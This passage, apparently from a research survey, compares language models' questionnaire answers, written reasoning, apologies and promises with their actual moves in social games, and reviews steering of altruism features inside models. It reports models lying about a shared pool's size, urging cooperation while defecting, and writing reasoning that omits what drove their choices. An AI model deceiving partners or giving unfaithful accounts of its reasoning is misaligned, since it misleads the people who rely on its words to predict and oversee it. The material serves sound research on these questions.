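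With no persona in the prompt, all three models' test answers gave an *a* of about 0.5, or a weight of about 1 on the partner's payoff, but their play gave an *a* close to zero in every game. The difference matters most clearly in the last round of the public goods game, where, leaving the environment aside, a player with a weight of 1 should contribute everything and a player with a weight of 0 nothing.

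Abels and colleagues checked the last round separately, because failures to plan ahead cannot affect it. In all three games, each model's moves earned it more than its test answers predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept their own payoffs high and left their partners with little.

The gap may have arisen because disclosing the partner's rule made the partner look like a program, and a model could give weight to another person's points but not to a program's. The wording of the games may also have contributed, since the researchers used only one description of each game. The result is still stronger evidence than the centipede comparison because it does not depend on a correlation across a few models. The same three models made choices about their own and others' payoffs in both settings, and the choices implied very different weights.

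In a second part of the study, the models received 23 personas with different priorities, and both their play and their test answers broadly followed the instructions. Preferences estimated from one game usually matched those estimated from another game better than the test answers did, especially for money and the environment. Because these comparisons are across personas, they show that assigned priorities carry over between games. They are not evidence that a model without a persona has its own priorities, although concern for the partner was consistently low in all three games.

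### Self-ratings and personality scores

Other questionnaires have a model describe itself, which is further removed from making a move in a game than dividing points in the SVO test. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, had 24 models rate themselves on 15 statements about altruism and make 17 choices between an option that favoured the chooser and one that favoured others. On average, the models rated themselves at 77.5% of the maximum and chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

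The difference of 12 percentage points that Andric interprets as overconfidence is between two figures on different scales. The 77.5% is an average rating of 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, converted so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%. A model that gives itself this rating is not predicting that it will choose the altruistic option in 77.5% of these scenarios. Harder scenarios would also widen the gap, even if the models stayed the same.

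The correlation between self-ratings and choices avoids this problem. It was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so models that rate themselves as more altruistic may choose somewhat more altruistically, but 24 models are too few to be sure. Grok 4 Fast rated itself at 89% and chose the altruistic option 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself at 81% and chose that option 85% of the time. The prompt told the models that they were advising a friend, so the choices measure what they recommend to someone else, not what they do with their own points.

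Broad personality scores are no better at predicting what models do. *The Personality Illusion* compared 12 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on tasks involving risk-taking, social bias, honesty and agreement with a user, none of which was a social dilemma. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen3-235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases and GPT-4o in 68%, but only Qwen was clearly above chance.

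Sakai and colleagues measured both personality and cooperation in language models. GPT-3.5 averaged 4.24 on agreeableness, the trait most relevant to cooperation, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 4.27, compared with 3.66 for people, on a scale from 1 to 5. Despite their almost identical scores, the models played differently when the prompt contained no profile. GPT-3.5 cooperated relatively often with partners that always defected or moved at random, while GPT-5 rarely did.

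The researchers did not calculate a correlation between agreeableness and cooperation, and three models with nearly equal agreeableness scores would not be enough to establish one. The comparison does show that models with nearly equal scores can play quite differently. The prompt told every model to get as many points as possible, so the comparison does not test how models play without an assigned motive. An agreeable model might have cooperated more without that instruction.

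### Stated principles and choices in context

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which observers infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, applied the distinction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They wrote 23 general questions about matters such as fairness, risk and reciprocity, and asked each in ten wordings. They then described specific situations in which each of two options matched one of the principles in the general question. Their measure of inconsistency was

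deviation = |share of specific choices that follow the principle − share of general answers that support it|.

The deviation averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini, so support for a principle changed by more than a third on average between the general question and the specific situations. For reciprocity, the principle closest to repeated social games, it was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 and 0.288 for Gemini. For fairness, it was 0.203 and 0.248. Claude made choices in the specific situations, but the researchers excluded it because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two answers.

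Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. In one example, GPT-4.1 agrees that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. It then has a self-driving car swerve when this would kill one person to save five, but not when it would kill two. The general question did not mention two deaths, so the model's answer did not cover that case. Another general question is whether people put attractiveness before money when choosing partners, which measures the model's belief about people rather than its own preference. The average deviation therefore mixes contradictions with reasonable changes of answer and mismatched questions.

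Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the situations were hypothetical too. A model that says what it would do when driving a car is giving another verbal answer. The same objection applies to most choices in social games, because the points have no use outside the prompt. But games do have consequences within the conversation, since a defection can change what the partner does next.

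In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show how much the measured inconsistency depends on the answers a model is allowed to give. They tested 24 models on 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness and justice. To measure stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority in general. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported some of the values. They ranked the values from each set of answers and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

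| Answers allowed in general questions | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of two values | One of two actions | Correlation varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Also "equal" or "it depends" | One of two actions | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Also "equal" or "it depends" | Also "equal" or "it depends" | Near zero or negative for many models |

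The second arrangement raises the correlation because the researchers drop neutral answers before ranking the values. A model that must choose between two values it treats as equal answers arbitrarily, which adds noise to the ranking. Dropping neutral answers leaves the firmer preferences, which better match the model's choices in the dilemmas. The higher correlation is therefore evidence only that a model's firm statements predict its choices.

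In the third arrangement, many models chose "it depends" or "equal" so often in the dilemmas that few definite choices remained to rank. The low correlations do not show that these models contradicted themselves, because often they had not made a definite choice that a later one could contradict.

The available options also affected the models' choices in Andric's experiment. In a pilot, Andric included a balanced option between the selfish and altruistic ones, and every model chose it every time. The 24 models varied in altruism only after Andric removed that option. Like the final version, a prisoner's dilemma has no middle option, while a public goods game lets a player contribute half. A model inclined to compromise could therefore seem to have a definite motive in a prisoner's dilemma and a moderate one in a public goods game.

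Mahajan and colleagues also tried using each model's reported values as an assigned motive. They put the model's own ranking of the 16 values in the system prompt and told it to choose the action that the higher-ranked value supported. This did not reliably bring its choices closer to the ranking. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. An earlier study they cite found improvements of about 23% with three values and 4% with six, so the length of the list may be part of the problem. The model also has to decide which values each action supports, and it may disagree with the researchers' labels. An SVO profile may be easier to apply because it describes only how to trade one's own points against another player's.

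### Reported motivation to do a task

The most favourable evidence for models' reports about themselves comes from outside games. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks, ranging from explaining code to counting to a billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all released before 2025. When the researchers repeated the question, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88 on average.

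The models did the tasks in separate conversations, and a language model graded the results. The table shows the average correlations between reported motivation and four measures of the work.

| Measure | Motivation reported before the task | Motivation reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Completion | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Effort and engagement | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

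When offered two tasks, models were also more likely to choose the one they had rated higher in another conversation. The researchers gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to pick one task from each and do it, but stopped the output once the model had chosen. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average than the other.

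These correlations do not show that motivation causes better work, because the difficulty of the tasks could produce much of the correlation. The type of task explained 68% of the variation in the ratings, with coding tasks rated high and repetitive ones low. A model that rates counting to a billion low will also fail to finish it, however motivated it is.

To test for a causal effect, Nahum and colleagues put short motivating or discouraging statements before the tasks. The motivating statements, including a promised reward of $1,000, raised reported motivation, but their effects on effort and performance varied between models and were not consistently positive. The discouraging statements lowered reported motivation and reliably made the work worse. One included the phrase "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. That statement could lower both reported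 motivation and effort even if reported motivation has no influence on effort.

In some of their ratings, the models also seem to repeat common ideas about what people enjoy. The researchers asked 162 participants to judge how motivated a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgments about people and 0.39 with those about AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they could not do.

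Other research supports the finding that models choose between tasks systematically. Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then start on them. When offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted 94.4% of further choices of the same kind.

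A model that chooses consistently may not work harder for what it chooses. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman offered models their preferred outcomes as incentives to perform better and found no reliable effect. This is a problem for using questionnaires to predict play, because a preference stated in a questionnaire would also have to influence what the model does in the game.

### Why reports predict effort better than cooperation

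The two groups of results partly measure different relationships. Nahum and colleagues compared many tasks within each model and found that a model tends to do better on the tasks it rates higher. Saponara and colleagues compared different models to see whether those with higher SVO scores cooperate more. Every model could rank its own tasks accurately even if the scores were useless for comparing one model with another.

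The questions also differ in how closely they match the behaviour. Nahum and colleagues asked about the same task that the model later did. The SVO test covers dividing points with a stranger, while the centipede game also requires the player to consider what its partner will do next. However, a close match does not guarantee that answers will agree with play. The tests that Abels and colleagues used concerned the same kinds of payoff as their games, but the models still did not play in line with their answers.

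A model's report about itself can look more predictive than it is when it comes from the same conversation as the behavior it is compared with. Nahum and colleagues collected the later motivation ratings in the same conversation as the task, with the model's answer in view, and these ratings had the higher correlations. A model that has just written a thorough answer can rate its motivation to match. This cannot explain their results for ratings made before the tasks or for choices between tasks, which came from separate conversations. Gu and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation because a model that can see its earlier statement often adjusts later choices to agree with it.

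The motivation study gives no direct evidence about selfishness or concern for others, because a model can work hard on a task without giving anything up for another player. It can report high motivation to write code, write it well, and still keep all its tokens in a public goods game. A more direct test would be to ask a model how much it wants to contribute in a particular game with a particular partner, then have it play that game in a new conversation. Repeating this over hundreds of games with different payoffs would show whether a model contributes more when it says it wants to contribute more.

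## Written reasons and promises compared with moves

A questionnaire answer and a move usually come from separate conversations. The reasoning an agent writes just before a move is much closer to the decision, because the model produces the move as a continuation of that text. This reasoning almost always agrees with the move. Promises and apologies to another player predict the next move less reliably, and how well they predict it depends heavily on the model.

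### Reasoning written just before the move

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had groups of four agents play a stag hunt for five rounds. The agents ran on six models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, every agent broadcast one word to the group, then gave its reasoning and its move in a single reply. If all four hunted stag, each got 10 points. Otherwise, agents that hunted hare got 3 points and agents that hunted stag got none. In some games, one or two players were programs that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare.

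The language models wrote 12,600 of these replies. They stated one intention in their reasoning and made the opposite move in only 29 of them (0.2%). In one of the 29, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "the safest choice is to Hunt Stag" and then hunted hare.

Such agreement is easy to achieve because reasoning of this kind tends to end by naming a move, which the model only has to copy into the next field. The count also covers only explicit contradictions, so it misses reasoning that leaves out what actually decided the move.

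An agent's reasoning can match its move even when neither follows the assigned motive. Every agent's prompt set maximising its own score as its "sole objective". To do this, an agent should hunt the stag only if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will, since 10 × 0.3 = 3. In one game, Qwen2.5-72B had seen the same player repeatedly hunt hare while broadcasting cooperative words. In the fifth round, Qwen acknowledged this, suggested that the repeated words might indicate "a growing trust", and hunted the stag again.

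In the second round of another game, Mixtral broadcast the word "commit" to the group, but moments later it hunted hare. It reasoned that a player who had just betrayed the group would probably do so again. Hunting hare was sensible for a selfish agent, and anyone reading the reasoning could have predicted it.

### Whether the reasoning causes the move

Close agreement between a model's written reasons and its moves could arise in several ways. The model might work out its reasons and then act on them, it might settle on a move early and then write a case for it, or the prompt might lead to both the reasons and the move. To tell these apart, researchers have to observe the decision while the model is still reasoning, or change the reasoning and see whether the move changes.

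In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of program, and asked it to consider its "long-run interest". To track the decision as the model reasoned, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent the model faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each answer.

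The reasoning in these games did more than justify a decision the model had already made. Against a program that always cooperated, the model identified its opponent 2% of the time before reasoning and 88% of the time afterwards. The probability that it would defect, the highest-scoring move, rose from 27% to 83%. Changes in the model's belief about its opponent also predicted later changes in its intended move better than the reverse. The belief settled between 29% and 88% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the opponent, while the intended move typically settled 98% of the way through. Removing certain sentences from the reasoning changed what the model predicted in later sentences.

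Reasoning sometimes made the decision worse. Against tit-for-tat, the probability of the best move fell from 71% to 35%. The model often came to believe it faced a program that always defects. In 95% of the rounds where its final guess about the opponent was wrong, it had identified the right one earlier. A reader who saw only the resulting defections might infer a hostile motive, even though the model had misjudged its opponent.

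A model can also settle on a decision well before stating it in the text. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a grid maze with no other player, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The direction the model favoured typically stopped changing halfway through its reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a direction, the preference had settled before that commitment, typically 523 tokens (several hundred words) earlier.

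The halfway and 98% figures differ partly because the studies define the decision point differently. In their maze study, Okcu and colleagues measured when the leading option stops changing, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured when the probabilities reach their final values. If the probability of defecting rises from 70% to 95% near the end, the decision settled early by the first measure and late by the second. The studies also used different models and tasks.

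Okcu and colleagues then took part of the reasoning from one decision and added it to the prompt for another, in which the model had chosen a different direction. When they made the model answer immediately, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the direction that matched the added reasoning and 13% to 17% to its original choice.

Adding a single sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to it every time if its confidence had been below 70%, and 62.5% of the time if its confidence had been at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the choice in about 10% of cases.

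Edits to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, had much less effect. Pushing them in a chosen direction worked in 3.6% of cases, no better than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at one layer for the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected the choice in 21% of cases at best. The researchers tried only a few kinds of edit, so others, such as changing features linked to altruism, might work better.

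The written text therefore influenced the choice, but it may not accurately report a motive, since the model also followed reasoning borrowed from a different situation. In a social game, a paragraph about teamwork could make cooperation more likely even if the model was only repeating its persona prompt.

Written reasoning may also omit relevant considerations. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words a model's internal layers are close to producing. In 97% of rounds, these included words such as "vulnerable", "naive" or "sucker" that never appeared in the written reasoning. This suggests that the model represented a risk of exploitation without mentioning it. But the method lists 20 candidate words at every position in a long text, so some could appear without affecting the decision. The researchers did not test whether removing these concepts changed the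 model's moves.

### When a belief and a goal do not predict the move

Someone who knows an agent's goal and its beliefs about its opponent could still predict the wrong move. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games. For the repeated two-option games, they stated in the prompt that all players wanted to maximise their payoff, and the models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

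The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activations. Its estimates were more accurate than those the models gave when asked. In about 95% of games, the best reply to the classifier's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The models also did not make full use of their own stated estimates.

One reason the models acted against their beliefs was a preference for the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best reply, but gave B much less when B was best. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, largely avoided acting against its beliefs in games with two options, but not in games with three. A move that doesn't fit an agent's goal is therefore weak evidence of a hidden motive, because the agent may have failed to act on its beliefs.

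### Apologies and the moves that follow

An apology for defecting suggests that the agent will cooperate next time, although it is not a promise. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents that apologise then cooperate, using GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In each of 8,160 games, the researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, could write up to 30 words, and chose a reason from a list. The copies then saw each other's messages, and each made a move.

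The table shows how often the agent that apologised, and its partner, cooperated in that move.

| Model | Agent, after exploiting its partner | Partner, after being exploited | Agent, after both defected | Partner, after both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

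GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after apologising. But they apologised after almost every defection, so there are too few cases without an apology to tell whether they would have cooperated less. Claude's apologies helped predict its next move. When it did not apologise, it cooperated only 41% of the time after exploiting its partner and 51% after mutual defection.

After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated 49% of the time when it apologised and 94% when it didn't. It also often apologised after being exploited, even though it had nothing to apologise for, and then cooperated only 20% of the time. Claude also cooperated less after being exploited if it apologised (48%) than if it didn't (68%). The agents chose when to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising itself changed the next move.

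The reasons the agents chose were no more reliable. In games where the prompt also described an earlier round, agents that had exploited their partner often gave "repair trust" as their reason. Both players then cooperated in about 74% of these games for Claude but 23% for Mistral.

In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. If doing this is a sign of good intentions, agents that take on points should be more likely to cooperate afterwards. Each model played 30 games in which one copy had just exploited the other. Claude took on points in 14 of these games and then cooperated in only 5 of them. Mistral took on points in all 30 and then cooperated in 18.

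Gemini cooperated in all 30 games but paid in only 8, so whether it paid did not help predict its next move. The payments may have influenced its partner, which cooperated in all 8 games with a payment and in only 4 of the other 22. Gemini's average payment was 5 points, and a payment of that size turns penalties of 0 and 10 into 5 each.

### Broken proposals and misnamed options

Ufeoshi and colleagues also print exchanges in which players' moves did not match what they wrote. The exchanges were selected as illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens. In one, Mistral expressed regret for exploiting its partner and wrote "Let's cooperate next round", but then both players defected.

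In another case, an apparent broken promise may have come from both agents trying to accommodate each other. Claude had exploited its partner, apologised, and proposed that both choose Option B, which was cooperation. The partner's message proposed that both choose Option A. Each agent then chose the option the other had proposed, so Claude chose A and exploited the partner again.

Some agents made the move they had proposed but mislabelled it. One Claude agent wrote "Let's both cooperate with OptionA going forward", and both players then chose A, which was defection. In the payment experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and each time both players then defected. In one of these games, after a round of mutual cooperation, Claude suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA" to reduce both penalties. Depending on the version of the game, that change would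 have raised each player's penalty from 2 to 6, from 2 to 8 or from 5 to 8. Since it hurts both players, the proposal looks more like a misreading of the payoffs than an attempt to exploit the partner.

Mistral's behaviour is harder to judge. After being exploited, it apologised in all 30 games of the payment experiment, wrote of rebuilding trust and encouraged both players to choose Option A. It then chose A every time, gaining at its partner's expense in the 21 games where the partner chose B. A reader could have predicted all 30 moves from the option Mistral named, but would have got every one wrong by trusting its talk of cooperation.

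Ufeoshi and colleagues do not conclude that any of this was deliberate deception. Option A was always defection, so a preference for the letter A, like the one Sobotka and colleagues found, could also have contributed to the defections. Swapping the labels would test this.

### Prosocial reasoning from bosses and kings

The experiments so far compare words with a choice between a few options. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), agents instead chose how much to take from a shared pool, so their reasoning can be compared with an amount. The pool started at $120, and whatever was left after each round doubled, up to $120. So a full pool could recover if the four agents took no more than $60 in total, or $15 each.

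Three agents chose first, and a more powerful fourth agent saw their choices before taking its own share. As a "boss", the fourth agent could take at most $30, the same limit as the others, while as a "king" it could take everything that remained. In a third version, the king also announced the size of the pool at the start of each round and could lie about it.

Two people labelled 360 samples of reasoning from six models as prosocial or individualistic, and their labels agreed closely. For the four models with mixed labels, the table compares the labels with what the powerful agents took. It omits GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, whose reasoning was mostly individualistic.

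| Role and model | Prosocial reasoning | Share of remaining pool taken | Rounds with more than an equal sustainable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, GPT-4o | 78% | 12% | 8% |
| Boss, GPT-5 | 80% | 37% | 100% |
| Boss, o3 | 83% | 18% | 25% |
| Boss, Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| King, GPT-4o | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| King, GPT-5 | 25% | 38% | 70% |
| King, o3 | 78% | 42% | 56% |
| King, Llama-3.3-70B | 57% | 40% | 50% |
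| King who can lie, GPT-4o | 50% | 48% | 82% |
| King who can lie, GPT-5 | 0% | 59% | 100% |
| King who can lie, o3 | 14% | 20% | 34% |
| King who can lie, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 87% | 100% |

Agents with more reasoning labelled prosocial tended to take a smaller share, but there were large exceptions. The correlation across these twelve rows is about −0.6.

GPT-5's reasoning as boss was 80% prosocial, yet it took more than an equal share in every round. The payoff rules help explain this. Each dollar an agent takes adds a third of a dollar to its payoff, while each dollar left in the pool adds a quarter of a dollar to everyone's. When a full pool will recover anyway, taking one more dollar raises the agent's payoff by 1/12 of a dollar and lowers the other three agents' combined payoff by 3/4 of a dollar. An agent should therefore take nothing if it values each other agent's payoff at more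 than 1/9 (about 0.11) of its own.

In most rounds, GPT-5's workers took about $9 each and the boss took about $30, for a total of $57, which is just low enough for a full pool to recover. A purely selfish boss with such workers should take the same amount, because it also benefits if the pool lasts. GPT-5's reasoning emphasised sustainability, but labelling such reasoning prosocial can confuse concern for the resource with concern for the other agents.

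o3 was an exception in the other direction. As a king who could lie, it gave mostly individualistic reasoning but took a smaller share than any other model in that role. It also announced a false pool size in 39 of 43 rounds. The labels may have reflected its plans to mislead the peasants, which the amount taken does not measure.

The labels also have limitations. Borah reports sampling ten pieces of reasoning for each model, game and role, which should give percentages in multiples of ten, but many of the reported percentages are not. Some of the reasoning stated the amount the agent planned to take, so knowing the planned move could have influenced the people labelling it. The labels come from a sample of rounds, while the amounts are averages over all rounds, so comparing each label with the move made in the same round would be a better test.

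### What a reader can infer

GPT-4o's kings show that written reasoning can predict a move well and still be a poor guide to motive. In games that lasted all 12 rounds, the king took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12. One king's reasoning changed as its move changed. In round 11, it wrote about sustainability and "maximizing long-term payoffs". In round 12, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability" and set out to maximise its own payoff.

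Anyone who read the round 12 reasoning could have predicted the larger take. Even in the last round, taking a dollar costs the other players nine times what the king gains, so an agent that gave their payoffs a modest weight would have left the money in the pool. Someone who read only the earlier rounds might have concluded that the king cared about the peasants.

If a model's reasoning ends with a clear decision, readers can be fairly confident that its move will match, at least when both come in the same reply. Unfinished reasoning is less reliable because the model may still reach a different decision. Readers can better judge a promise or apology by looking at what the same model has done after similar messages and outcomes. It also helps to check which option the agent has proposed, regardless of what the agent calls that option.

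Stated reasons are better treated as hypotheses about motive. Testing one requires a situation in which different motives would lead to different moves. The king faced such a situation in the last round, when preserving the pool no longer served its own interest. The o3 agents that wrote about information as a bargaining chip faced one when they were offered a bonus for sharing it, which a strongly competitive agent should still have refused.

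## Changing the motive inside the model

A model's written reasons are part of its output, so they don't establish what happens inside the model between reading "You are selfish" and choosing a move. When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can inspect and change the numbers the model computes as it runs. If a motive prompt works by putting the model into a particular internal state, producing that state without the prompt should change the model's choices in the same way.

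*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tests this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, using dictator-game prompts that differ only in whether they contain the word "generous" or "selfish". The researchers averaged the valid amounts among the model's ten most likely next tokens, weighting each by its probability, rather than recording just one answer.

### Two words with unequal effects

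The model gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it generous, 22.1% when the prompt called it selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used the neutral term "a decision maker". Compared with the neutral prompt, "selfish" lowered giving by 24.3 percentage points and "generous" raised it by 2.7. Without the neutral prompt, researchers would have seen the 27-point gap but not that "selfish" accounted for nine-tenths of it.

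The generous prompt had little effect because the model already gave almost half. The rules allow larger gifts, but this model responded to "generous" roughly as if it meant "fair".

A model with a different default can show the opposite asymmetry. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found that Qwen 2.5-7B gave only $15 of $100 on average without instruction. Across six games, lines encouraging altruism made its answers more altruistic, but lines encouraging self-interest changed them little.

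### Finding the features

Llama-3.1-8B processes text in 32 layers. In each layer, it represents every token with 4,096 numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads many concepts over the same numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features:

activations ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant.

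Each *d* is a feature's fixed direction, a list of 4,096 numbers, and each *a* is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. The autoencoders in this study have 262,144 features per layer. Researchers can often guess what a feature represents from the text that activates it or the words it makes more likely. But the features may not form a complete list, as *Steering LLMs?* (2026) points out.

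To find the relevant features, the researchers subtracted the activations under the selfish prompt from those under the generous one and measured how far the difference pointed in each feature's direction. They repeated this with eight other pairs of prompts that varied the sum of money, the phrasing or the adjectives. They kept a feature only if it ranked among the top 1,000 in its layer for every pair and always pointed the same way. The candidates were the strongest 2,048 of these, or 0.024% of all features.

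They then sorted the candidates by the kinds of task that activated them. Three sets of questions called for quick judgments, such as the sentiment of a sentence, and three required multi-step reasoning, such as school arithmetic. Of the features active often enough to classify, they labelled the third that leaned most towards quick judgments "System 1" (327 features) and the third that leaned most towards reasoning "System 2" (328). The names come from a theory of human thinking, but the researchers do not claim that the model has these two systems.

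### Swapping features between prompts

A feature can differ between two prompts without affecting the answer. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of cultural reasoning, found features that predicted a model's response far better than they controlled it. Activation patching tests whether a feature controls the response by copying its strength from one run of the model into another. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 under the generous prompt and 1 under the selfish prompt. The researcher runs the model with the generous prompt but sets this feature to 1. If giving falls, the feature influences the choice.

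Under the generous prompt, setting the System 2 features to their selfish values lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same with the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 point, and with an equally large random sample of unclassified candidates by 0.6 points. Setting features to their generous values under the selfish prompt gave similar results in the opposite direction.

Changing 328 features moved the model about 38% of the way from its generous to its selfish behaviour, with the prompt unchanged. This is good evidence that the persona word acts partly through these features. It is weaker evidence that reasoning matters more than quick judgment, because the System 2 features are more common in layers 21 to 26 and the System 1 features in layers 13 to 20. Features closer to the output may have more effect on the answer whatever they represent.

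Some of the features may also represent the answer rather than a motive. One System 2 feature makes the tokens "zero" and "0" more likely, and another favours "split" and "50". The researchers used a word list to label the first as self-interest and the second as fairness. But copying a feature that favours "0" into a run where the model has to give a number could lower that number without making the model more selfish.

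### One direction in several games

Patching needs a second prompt to copy from. A steering vector avoids this. It is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations while the model answers. Here, they multiplied each System 1 or System 2 feature's direction by the difference in its strength between the two prompts, and added the results within each layer to get a vector *f*. They then ran the model with the neutral prompt and changed its activations to

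new activations = old activations + *α* × *f*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards its state under the generous prompt, and a negative *α* pushes it towards its state under the selfish prompt. In the dictator game, positive values moved giving towards an equal split, and negative values moved it towards zero.

The researchers built the vector from the dictator game alone, but it also affected other games without modification. In the trust game, the first player sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with *α* = 1 and 2.8% with *α* = −1. The generous direction had the larger effect here because the model started near the bottom of the range. The vector also shifted public goods contributions and ultimatum game offers in the expected directions. The model therefore seems to reuse some of the same internal state across several social choices.

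To check whether the vector simply raised or lowered any number the model gave, the researchers applied it to three short puzzles with numerical answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together, the bat costs $10 more than the ball, and the model has to give the price of the ball. Steering made almost no difference to the answers. This is evidence against a general push towards larger or smaller numbers, but a puzzle with one correct answer may be harder to influence than a choice that has no correct answer.

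If steering only shifted the agent's answer between "about half" and "almost nothing", that would still explain much of the transfer, since in most of these games the answer is an amount to give away. The exception is the second player in the ultimatum game, who states the smallest offer it will accept. Positive steering raised this minimum, but an agent that cared more about the other player's payoff should lower it, since a rejection leaves both with nothing. The result fits a norm of equal division better than altruism, but it also fits a push towards the middle of the range.

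Asking the model how much it would keep would help separate these explanations. A selfish state should then produce numbers near 100, while a push towards "0" would make the model give everything away. None of the study's allocation prompts is worded this way.

### Evidence from other models

The closest replication on larger models is *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built vectors from pairs of prompts such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", and applied them to four models with between 13 and 27 billion parameters: Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. In the dictator game, one direction moved offers towards zero and the other towards half. Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, moved towards equal offers only when the researchers applied the vector extremely strongly.

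The prompts used to build these vectors disguised the dictator game as a currency trade, so the effect did not depend on the usual framing of sharing a pot of money. However, the prompts contrasted optimising with being fair. An agent can optimise for any goal, so the vector may represent treating the task as a calculation as much as caring about oneself.

Sun and Zhang had Qwen 2.5-7B answer 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping colleagues, with altruistic and non-altruistic instructions, and averaged the difference in activations to get a vector. Adding three times this vector raised giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55. This is better evidence of a general prosocial state than the same result from a vector built from the game itself, because a vector from everyday dilemmas is less likely to represent a particular number.

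Steering Qwen in the opposite direction worked poorly. Moderate steering made it slightly more self-interested, but stronger steering increased its offers again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. The baseline offer of $15 also left little room for offers to fall, though this cannot explain why they rose. They might have risen because strong steering in either direction made the answers less coherent.

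Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The model played the ultimatum game, deciding whether to accept a share of 100 tokens, and by default it accepted offers above about 30. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether it would accept, then used the classifier's direction as a steering vector. By varying the vector's strength, they could move the lowest accepted offer between roughly 30 and 60. Prompts were at least as effective here, since an altruistic persona lowered that threshold to 10.

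Fan and colleagues count accepting a low offer as altruism, but a purely selfish player also accepts any positive offer, because rejecting it pays nothing. Their direction therefore cannot distinguish the two motives. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, the generous direction made the model demand more in the same role, so two directions labelled "altruism" can have opposite effects on the same decision.

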